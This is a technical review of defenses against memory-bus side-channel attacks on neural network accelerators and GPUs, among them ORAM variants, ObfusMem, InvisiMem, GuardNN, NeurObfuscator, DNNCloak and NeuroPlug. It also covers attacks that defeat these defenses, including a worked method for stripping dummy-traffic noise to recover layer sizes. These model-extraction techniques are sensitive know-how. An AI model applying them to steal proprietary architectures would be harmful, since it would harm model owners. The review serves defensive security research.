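An ordinary memory module needs readable addresses because it has no key to decrypt them. Two designs from 2017, ObfusMem and InvisiMem, put encryption circuits in the memory so that the processor can encrypt addresses too. The memory decrypts each request and makes a single access, without oblivious RAM's tree or the need to move other blocks.

The encryption has to change with every message, because if the same address always produced the same encrypted value, an observer could match a read to an earlier write without knowing the address. Reads and writes also have to look alike, or the observer could tell when a layer is producing output. If a computer has several memory modules, the observer can see which one receives each request, unless the processor sends dummy requests to the others.

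ObfusMem encrypts both commands and addresses. Its designers measured an average slowdown of 10.9% and estimated that it is about ten times as fast as ORAM. Unlike ORAM, it needs no extra memory space and adds no writes.

*InvisiMem* (Aga and Narayanasamy, 2017) also hides timing by having the processor and memory exchange packets at a constant rate, whether or not there is anything to send. The paper reports overheads in speed, space, energy and bandwidth one to two orders of magnitude below those of earlier solutions. Of the defenses described so far, this one comes closest to hiding an architecture, because an observer who sees only a steady stream of packets can't count a layer's accesses. The total run time would still be visible without further padding, because the stream has to end at some point.

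InvisiMem also lets the processor check that data is fresh without the large tree of checksums usually needed. Such a check would address the weakness that Battering RAM and DDRop exploit.

The main obstacle is that InvisiMem uses stacked memory, with a layer of logic circuits at the bottom. A patent on the design, *Trusted computing system with enhanced memory*, explains that such memory accepts requests as packets. With standard DDR memory, the processor instead sends low-level commands to select a row and then a column and to control the timing of each step, so there is no packet to encrypt.

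Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2023) designed a protection against replayed data for ordinary DDR memory. They object that secure channels to packet-based memory serve only "a very small niche domain", require fundamental changes to the memory system, and assume that the whole module is trustworthy. An attacker who could tap the wires between a module's decryption circuit and its memory chips would see the real addresses.

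Stacked memory such as HBM reduces that last risk because those wires are inside the stack. But HBM is already hard to probe, so encrypting addresses would be more useful for the GDDR memory on graphics cards and for server memory that holds part of a large model.

### Protecting the data and leaving the addresses visible

After the 2018 attack, Hua, Zhang and Suh worked with Muhammad Umar to design GuardNN, a secure accelerator. It encrypts the inputs, weights and feature maps but does not hide the addresses. The secrets it is meant to protect are the user's data and the weights.

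The fixed schedule of a neural network reduces the overhead of encrypting memory. To encrypt every write freshly, a processor normally has to track how many times it has written each block, and storing those counts in memory creates extra traffic. An accelerator can instead calculate the counts from which layer it is running and when that layer writes each part of its output. A GuardNN prototype on an FPGA slowed inference by only about 3%.

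The 2018 attack would therefore still work on GuardNN. GuardNN suits a hospital that runs a public network on private scans, but a company that wants to keep its network's design secret would need additional protection.

### Oblivious lookup for embedding tables

The embedding table is the one important exception to a dense language model's fixed addresses, because the address of each row the model reads reveals a token. Recommendation systems look up a user's past clicks or purchases in the same way, in tables that can reach terabytes. ORAM was designed to hide which addresses are read, so it protects both the tokens and the user's history.

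Hiding the table lookup also adds little to a language model's memory traffic, because the lookup is a tiny part of the model's work. For a table with 128,000 rows of 8 KB, Path ORAM would need 18 levels, so each lookup would move 144 rows, or about 1.2 MB. The eight-billion-weight model reads 16 GB to produce a token, more than 13,000 times as much. The observer would still learn how many tokens the prompt contained.

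*LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) reduced the overhead further for training, where the upcoming examples can be determined in advance. Suppose that the next batch will need four particular rows. When the controller last handles those rows before that batch, it assigns them all to the same random path, so one path read later fetches all four. Older methods that group neighboring rows gained little, because the rows a batch needs are scattered almost at random across the table.

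Grouping rows makes the stash fill faster, because several blocks need space on the same path at once. Rajat and colleagues therefore gave the tree larger buckets near the root, where space most often runs short. LAORAM ran 5 times as fast as Path ORAM on a recommendation data set and 5.4 times as fast on a language data set.

This method is hard to apply to a chatbot because the service can't know what users will type next, so it can't put the right rows on the same path in advance. A simpler solution for a small table is to read every row for each lookup and keep only the one needed. A designer could also replace the table with a small dense network that calculates each row from the token and would access the same addresses for every token. OTRO protects an earlier step, the conversion of text to tokens.

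The experts in a mixture-of-experts model pose a different problem because they are few and very large. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses six of the 64 experts in each expert layer for each token. Reading all 64 would hide which six it uses but increase expert traffic by a factor of about 10.7. Path ORAM, with the 64 experts in a seven-level tree, would move 56 experts for each one the model needs. Reading all 64 would therefore move about a fifth as much data as Path ORAM, though it would still give up most of the savings that experts provide.

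### Telekine's fixed-rate messages

An observer of the link between a processor and a GPU can learn from the timing of commands even when the contents are encrypted. Hunt and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker could classify ImageNet pictures by timing the GPU's kernels. They designed Telekine to prevent this.

With Telekine, the program that handles the user's data runs on the user's trusted computer and sends commands to a protected GPU in the cloud. Its messages have a fixed size and follow a fixed schedule, so it splits large transfers into equal pieces and sends an empty message when no command is ready. The cloud provider's software carries the messages but can't learn anything about the picture from their size or timing.

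Training image classifiers with Telekine, which hides both the volume and timing of traffic on the link, took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected GPU in the same computer. This moderate slowdown is much smaller than ORAM's because Telekine is designed for an observer who can't see the GPU's own memory, which carries most of the traffic.

Telekine is designed to hide the user's data, and it allows the schedule to depend on the model. A larger network would still need more messages or more time. To hide the architecture, an owner would have to run many different networks on the same schedule, at the speed of the slowest.

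### Prototypes and products

Most of these defenses exist only as simulations or research prototypes.

| Design | What it hides | Reported cost or gain | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path ORAM | which address, and whether a request is a read or a write | 576 accesses per request for 16 GB | FPGA prototype |
| Palermo | the same | 2.8 times as fast as Ring ORAM | simulation and circuit design |
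| ObfusMem | addresses and commands | 10.9% slower | simulation |
| InvisiMem | addresses and the timing of requests | one to two orders of magnitude below earlier designs | simulation |
| GuardNN | data, but not addresses | about 3% slower | FPGA prototype |
| LAORAM | which rows of an embedding table | 5 to 5.4 times as fast as Path ORAM | research software |
| Telekine | size and timing of messages to a GPU | 10% to 22% slower | working software on GPUs without the protection it assumes |

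Ye and colleagues note that the messaging service Signal uses ORAM for contact discovery, the process of finding which of a person's contacts also use Signal. The server looks up a limited number of phone numbers for each person, so even a large overhead per lookup is tolerable. Such overhead would be harder to tolerate in a language model, which reads billions of weights for every token.

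## Disguising the network with padding, dummy traffic and compression

Oblivious RAM can increase memory traffic by a factor of hundreds, so designers have looked for ways to mislead an observer with less overhead. They add dummy memory accesses, change the layers without changing the network's outputs, or compress the data so that its volume no longer matches the size of a layer. The reported overheads mostly range from 2% to 40%, and some compressed designs run faster than an unprotected chip.

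These defenses offer no guarantee like ORAM's. Random noise alone does little, since noise of up to 30% only doubled DeepSniffer's error rate. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that an attacker could undo the earlier disguises by running the victim network at most 60,000 times. Their design looks harder to undo, but most of the evidence comes from their own simulations, and one of their main figures overstates the design's strength.

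### Shuffling addresses near the layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues tried to hide when one layer ends and the next begins. Shortly before the change, their processor moves some of the data to new addresses in a secret order. An observer can then no longer match reads to writes in that part of memory, so they can't tell exactly where the layer ends.

Moving the data must not reveal its new order. In the simplest method, the processor reads a block of addresses from first to last, keeps the data on the chip, and then writes it back in its new order, again from the first address to the last. The observer sees the same sequence of addresses whatever the new order is. Liu and colleagues used the Melbourne shuffle, a more efficient method that needs much less on-chip storage. After the shuffle, the processor reads each value directly from its new address, whereas ORAM adds work to every access.

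They also shuffled all the addresses once, at compile time, so that neighboring values no longer have neighboring addresses. Finally, they added dummy accesses until the processor had read and written every shuffled address once. The attacker then knows only the maximum number of real accesses, so the exact equations of the 2018 attack become inequalities with many more solutions.

The overhead depends on how many addresses the processor shuffles at each boundary. In simulations of four small networks, shuffling 64 addresses increased memory accesses by 4.5% on average, and shuffling 512 increased them by 39%. The ordinary attack left between one and eight possible architectures for each network, and the full defense raised that number by many orders of magnitude.

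On larger networks the overhead falls, because 512 addresses are a smaller share of each layer, but the disguise also becomes less effective. AlexNet's second layer writes 43,264 values, and an attacker could still estimate that number to within a little over 2% if up to 512 accesses were hidden at each end. Many possible architectures fit that range, but few have the round numbers that designers prefer.

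### Changing the layers but not the answers

Li and colleagues designed NeurObfuscator for ordinary GPUs. It changes the network itself by replacing calculations with different ones that give the same answer. Suppose a channel contains the value 6 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.5 to get 3. The owner can duplicate the channel and use two weights of 0.25 instead. The result is still 3, but the layer now has an extra channel.

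The tool can also:

- split a convolution into two or four smaller ones
- insert a layer that passes its input on unchanged
- add the output of a layer whose weights are all zero
- surround a filter with zeros to make it wider
- add an array of zeros to a feature map
- stop the compiler from merging some operations
- change how the compiler divides a layer's work into blocks

Some of these changes add a lot of run time. Adding an all-zero layer increases the run time of the affected layer by 70% to 130%, while splitting a convolution in two increases it by 21% to 27%. NeurObfuscator therefore searches for the combination that confuses an attacker most while keeping the network's run time under a limit. It tries a set of combinations, keeps the best half and varies them.

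Disguising ResNet-18 added only 2% to its run time, and the layer sequence that an attacker's predictors would recover was 44 insertions, deletions or replacements away from the real one. The same predictors made almost no mistakes on undisguised networks. In a separate test, disguising a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels made it look like one with 207 and 93, and added 2% to that layer's run time.

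Li and colleagues took these measurements on real GPUs, but they had trained the predictors on undisguised networks. An attacker who expects a disguise can train on disguised networks instead. Ahmadi and colleagues disguised 2,000 random networks with NeurObfuscator and trained a program, which works much like language translation software, to turn the disguised layer sequences back into the originals.

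The NeuroUnlock attack reduced the error rate on 200 random networks by 52% on average, leaving almost half of the errors. A network rebuilt with it lost only 1.4% in accuracy. The attacker needs a copy of the obfuscation tool, but Li and colleagues had published theirs. In the test, the attacker also already knew every layer's dimensions.

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute their attack's success to predictable patterns in how NeurObfuscator chooses its changes. Their alternative, ReDLock, chooses the number and type of changes at random and was 2.16 times as resistant to the attack.

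### When the disguise is worth stealing

An attacker can also skip this step and train the disguised architecture. In *ObfuNAS*, Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) describe a victim network that was 77.2% accurate on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. A disguise chosen only for its difference from the victim reached 93.02% when trained. This is an extreme case because the victim was so poor that many other designs would have beaten it.

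Zhou and colleagues choose disguises that make a copied architecture hard to train. For instance, the owner can add a shortcut between two layers and multiply its output by zero, so that it has no effect on the owner's network. An attacker who copies the architecture doesn't know about the zero, so the shortcut affects how the copy's layers learn. A search program looks for the disguise that gives the lowest accuracy after training, within a limit on extra arithmetic.

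The table gives the accuracy an attacker would reach by training each disguised architecture. For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues left out two of NeurObfuscator's eight changes. The NAS-Bench-101 networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the AlphaNet networks classify the larger ImageNet images.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ObfuNAS disguise | Extra arithmetic for ObfuNAS | NeurObfuscator disguise |
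|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, small | 84.61% | 82.65% | none | 87.11% |
| NAS-Bench-101, medium | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% | 91.73% |
| NAS-Bench-101, large | 93.67% | 92.94% | none | 93.53% |
| AlphaNet A0 | 77.78% | 77.41% | 31% | 77.96% |
| AlphaNet A6 | 80.82% | 80.85% | 12% | 81.23% |

With the disguise, the attacker's copy was at most 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the victim, and on AlphaNet the disguise made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues argue that losing even 1% makes the theft meaningless. That may be true for a competitor who wants the best possible design, but someone who only wants a free classifier would probably accept 87% accuracy instead of 89.6%.

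Counting only the extra arithmetic also underestimates the slowdown. A false shortcut can mislead someone watching the memory bus only if the chip actually reads the old feature map again, which takes time even though it adds no multiplications.

### Splitting layers and keeping part of them on the chip

*DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) changes the accelerator instead of the network. The accelerator splits each layer into sublayers. Each sublayer reads the previous one's output and writes it back together with its own, so the observer sees layer boundaries that don't exist. The accelerator also keeps a random share of each feature map in a 32 KB buffer, which makes the map look smaller than it is.

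Pooling layers would still stand out because they access memory about 32 times per millisecond, compared with about 95 for convolutions. The chip adds dummy accesses to make the rates equal and scrambles the addresses so the observer can't recognize the dummies.

The 2018 attack narrowed AlexNet to 24 possible architectures. Che and Wang calculated that this number rose to 1.28 × 10¹³ when the chip split each layer into an average of 32 sublayers. They also trained a network that treated the sublayers as real layers, and it was 0.91% accurate on a task with 100 categories, no better than guessing, while the original reached 57.3%. However, this test assumes that the attacker doesn't try to merge the sublayers.

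In simulations, the disguise increased the time spent on memory accesses by 26%. The complete design needed 14% less time than an unprotected chip, but only because Che and Wang also pruned 40% of the weights and stored the rest compactly. An owner could prune the network without disguising it, so 26% is a better measure of the disguise's overhead.

DNNCloak gets part of its saving from weaker encryption. It shuffles the weights within each small block and encrypts only the record of their positions, so someone reading the memory would see the real values but not their order.

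### Packing compressed data into equal bins

HuffDuff, the attack on sparse chips, depends on small changes in the volume of compressed data. Shrivastava and Sarangi designed SparseLock to hide these changes. The chip compresses and encrypts the data, packs it into bins of equal size and always transfers whole bins. With 60 KB bins, for example, an output that compresses to 130,000 bytes for one picture and 130,010 for another would need three bins both times.

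The number of bins still tends to grow with layer size, so an observer could learn something from the total. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that their chip is about 47% faster than DNNCloak, mainly because it compresses the data better.

### Compiler optimization as a defense

A compiler can change a network's memory traffic while making it run faster. In *Compilation as a Defense*, Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023) tested this with TVM, whose automatic tuner tries different ways of organizing each layer's work. They tuned four networks for an Nvidia A100 GPU with up to 500 trials, then attacked them with DeepSniffer. They scored its predictions from 0, if the predicted architecture had nothing in common with the real one, to 1, if it matched.

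After 500 trials, the score fell 43% for the object detector YoloV4, from 0.222 to 0.126, and 40% for DenseNet121, from 0.168 to 0.101. All the tuning took 83 GPU-hours.

The attack was already failing before tuning, since a score of 0.222 is far below DeepSniffer's original results, so these preliminary findings don't show that tuning would stop a working attack. Attackers have also adapted to compilers, as in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, and TVM's standard tuning is predictable.

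A compiler might hide more of a network's architecture if it chose schedules for secrecy as well as speed. *NNReArch* (2022) presents a tool that does this on an open-source accelerator, with one mode that balances secrecy against speed and another that prioritizes secrecy. But the tool is meant to reduce leaks through electromagnetic signals, so its results don't show how well this would work against someone watching memory traffic.

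### Three ways to remove the noise

Shrivastava and Sarangi describe all these defenses with one formula. If X is the true measurement, such as the amount of data a layer writes, the observer sees X + N, where N is the noise from the disguise. The true value stays the same from run to run, so the attacker only has to work out the noise. They propose three methods:

- **Averaging many runs.** The attacker repeats the measurement and takes the average or the smallest result, which removes noise that varies around zero or sometimes disappears.
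- **Learning the design's constants.** If the noise never falls below a fixed amount, the attacker can subtract that amount after learning it from an insider. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a design should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.
- **Using knowledge of similar networks.** The attacker discards results that would make no sense in a real network.

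Suppose a layer writes 43,264 values, as AlexNet's second layer does. On every run, a hypothetical chip adds 5,000 dummy writes, plus a new random number of further ones from 0 to 999.

| Run | Real writes | Fixed padding | Random padding | Total the observer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,264 | 5,000 | 412 | 48,676 |
| 2 | 43,264 | 5,000 | 37 | 48,301 |
| 3 | 43,264 | 5,000 | 873 | 49,137 |
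| 4 | 43,264 | 5,000 | 0 | 48,264 |

The attacker sees only the last column and keeps the smallest total. After 5,000 runs, there is more than a 99% chance that the random padding was zero at least once. An attacker who knows about the fixed padding then subtracts its 5,000 from the smallest total, 48,264, and gets exactly 43,264.

If the attacker knows only that the fixed padding is between 4,500 and 5,500, there are 1,001 possible true sizes. But feature maps are usually square, and common channel counts include 64, 128, 192, 256, 384 and 512. Square maps with those channel counts can have only two sizes in the range, 43,200 (a 15 by 15 map with 192 channels) and the correct 43,264.

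Shrivastava and Sarangi use a looser rule, keeping only numbers divisible by a perfect square larger than 1. About 39% of whole numbers meet this rule, so most of the narrowing has to come from other knowledge about how people design networks.

### Did these methods break the earlier defenses?

Shrivastava and Sarangi write that their three methods broke every earlier defense they considered, including those of Liu, Li, Zhou, Che and their colleagues, in at most 60,000 runs. They didn't have 7-nanometer chips, but they estimate that the runs would take 8 to 10 hours on them, or about half a second each. The owner of a device could easily spend that long on the attack.

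Some of their examples are also less convincing than the overall claim. To defeat Liu and colleagues' defense, they discard any write that the next layer never reads. In a small version of VGG16's first layer, this removes 784 dummy writes and leaves the 1,568 real ones. But Liu and colleagues specify that the processor reads and writes every shuffled address, so the filter might miss some of the dummies.

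For NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, they give the example of a fixed 22,400 units of noise that an insider could reveal. But in those schemes the extra work is part of the disguised network, not a constant in the chip. Averaging measurements would only give a more precise estimate of the disguised size, and an insider who knew the changes could leak the original architecture directly. NeuroUnlock is better evidence against NeurObfuscator because Ahmadi and colleagues tested it on disguised networks running on a GPU.

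Shrivastava and Sarangi's attack on DNNCloak relies on a sublayer writing back the previous sublayer's output unchanged. An observer who sees the same encrypted data again can recognize a dummy write. This works if equal data always produces equal ciphertext, as on the servers that WireTap attacked. Che and Wang chose an encryption method for DNNCloak that never reuses its one-time pads, which should make the repeated values look different. Shrivastava and Sarangi also argue that an attacker who knows the size of DNNCloak's buffer can correct for the data the buffer hides, and different encryption wouldn't prevent that.

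### Multiplying as well as adding

NeuroPlug adds noise too, but it first changes the volume by compressing the data. The observer sees

- Y = C × X + N

where C is the fraction of the data that remains after compression, and N comes mainly from space that the chip deliberately leaves empty. C depends on the picture and the network, so the chip's designers don't know it and no insider among them can leak it.

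The chip orders the pieces of each feature map along a space-filling curve, a single line that passes through all of them. It compresses them in that order and packs them into 60 KB bins with random gaps, much as SparseLock does. Every bin takes the same time to process. The settings that control the noise are part of the key supplied with the encrypted model, so the owner can change them.

If a feature map is too large to fit on the chip, the chip has to read the same weights once for each part of the map, and an attacker could still count those reads to learn how many parts there are. NeuroPlug therefore stores several copies of the weights one after another, so the chip appears to read new data each time. The first layer needs extra protection because the attacker supplies its input and could calculate how well that input compresses. The chip therefore mixes dummy data into that layer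 before compressing it.

Suppose an attacker removes all the added noise and is left with 20,000 values. That is the true size only if the data wasn't compressed. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that compression shrank data in nine well-known networks by a factor of between 1.5 and 40, so the true size could be anywhere from 30,000 to 800,000 values. Running the same picture again gives the same compression, and a different picture changes it in a way the attacker can't predict.

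The attacker can still work out a minimum for the true size from each measurement after removing the added noise, because C can't be more than 1. An attacker who can choose the inputs could look for pictures that compress badly, which would raise that minimum.

### What a search space of 10⁷⁰ means

Shrivastava and Sarangi say that compression increases the number of possibilities by a factor of about 10⁷⁰, even after the attacker has filtered out as much noise as possible. But in their own test on VGG16, compression increases the number by a factor of only about 10⁴⁴, from about 10²⁶ with added noise alone to about 10⁷⁰.

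Even the corrected number is a poor measure of how hard the network is to find. It is calculated by ranking the possible sizes of each layer from most to least likely, counting the guesses needed to reach the real size, and multiplying the counts for all the layers. If each of VGG16's 16 layers needed the same number of guesses, a product of 10⁷⁰ would mean about 24,000 guesses per layer.

Multiplying the counts assumes that knowing one layer doesn't help an attacker guess the next. In practice, designers repeat blocks and often double the number of channels when they halve a map's width. Hua and colleagues used such regularities to narrow the possible structures for SqueezeNet to nine. VGG16 is also a famous public design, so an attacker who tried well-known networks first would reach it after a few guesses.

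Shrivastava and Sarangi also trained the attacker's nine best candidates. These reached only 10% to 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so the traffic seems to have been no help. But an attacker who only wants a working classifier could ignore the traffic and start from a standard design, because almost any sensible design does better than these candidates. In the copying experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a simple network trained from scratch on only 1,000 pictures reached 50%.

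### How much NeuroPlug still leaks

A more direct test measures how closely the traffic follows the real layer sizes. Shrivastava and Sarangi built their own versions of two rival defenses and compared them with NeuroPlug and with random data. They used three measures, and lower values mean less leakage in each. Mutual information shows how much the traffic reveals about the hidden value, correlation shows how closely the traffic and that value rise and fall together, and Fisher information limits how precisely an attacker could estimate the value.

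| Memory traffic from | Mutual information | Correlation | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.658 |
| DNNCloak | 0.846 | 0.923 | 0.038 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.436 | 0.243 | 0.057 |
| Random data | 0.234 | 0.211 | 0.123 |

NeuroPlug does much better than DNNCloak on two measures and slightly worse on Fisher information. Random data has higher Fisher information than either, so that measure may not be reliable here. NeuroPlug's mutual information is still almost twice that of random data.

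The traffic also passed a standard test for randomness, but a different test, or an attack designed to target NeuroPlug, might still detect a pattern.

The design deliberately leaves some information visible. An observer can still tell that a shortcut exists, but can't easily tell where it starts. The published results cover only convolutional networks, although Shrivastava and Sarangi expect the design to work for transformers too.

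No other team appears to have published an attack on NeuroPlug, which may only mean that nobody has tried. NeurObfuscator also looked strong until Ahmadi and colleagues trained a program specifically to undo it.

### The price of the extra speed

In simulations, NeuroPlug was about 15% faster than DNNCloak. This is plausible because NeuroPlug compresses both weights and feature maps, while DNNCloak compresses only weights. The empty space and dummy data still cancel part of the speedup from compression. SparseLock's reported lead over DNNCloak was larger, at 47%, but the two sets of simulations may not be directly comparable.

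The extra circuits also take up about 1.6 square millimeters by Shrivastava and Sarangi's estimate, which is 29% of the area of the 5.5-square-millimeter accelerator they used as an example, though they call the overhead modest. Such circuits couldn't be added to most chips already on sale, so the owners of those chips would have to rely on software.

The newest software defense, CloakLM, has a more limited aim, which Jain and colleagues describe as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It restricts traffic between the host and the GPU so that an attacker collects data more slowly and less accurately, and it scatters a model's layers around GPU memory so that their positions don't reveal their order. These delays could defeat a technician who has only a few minutes alone with a server, but they would matter much less to a customer who owns the machine and can record for weeks.
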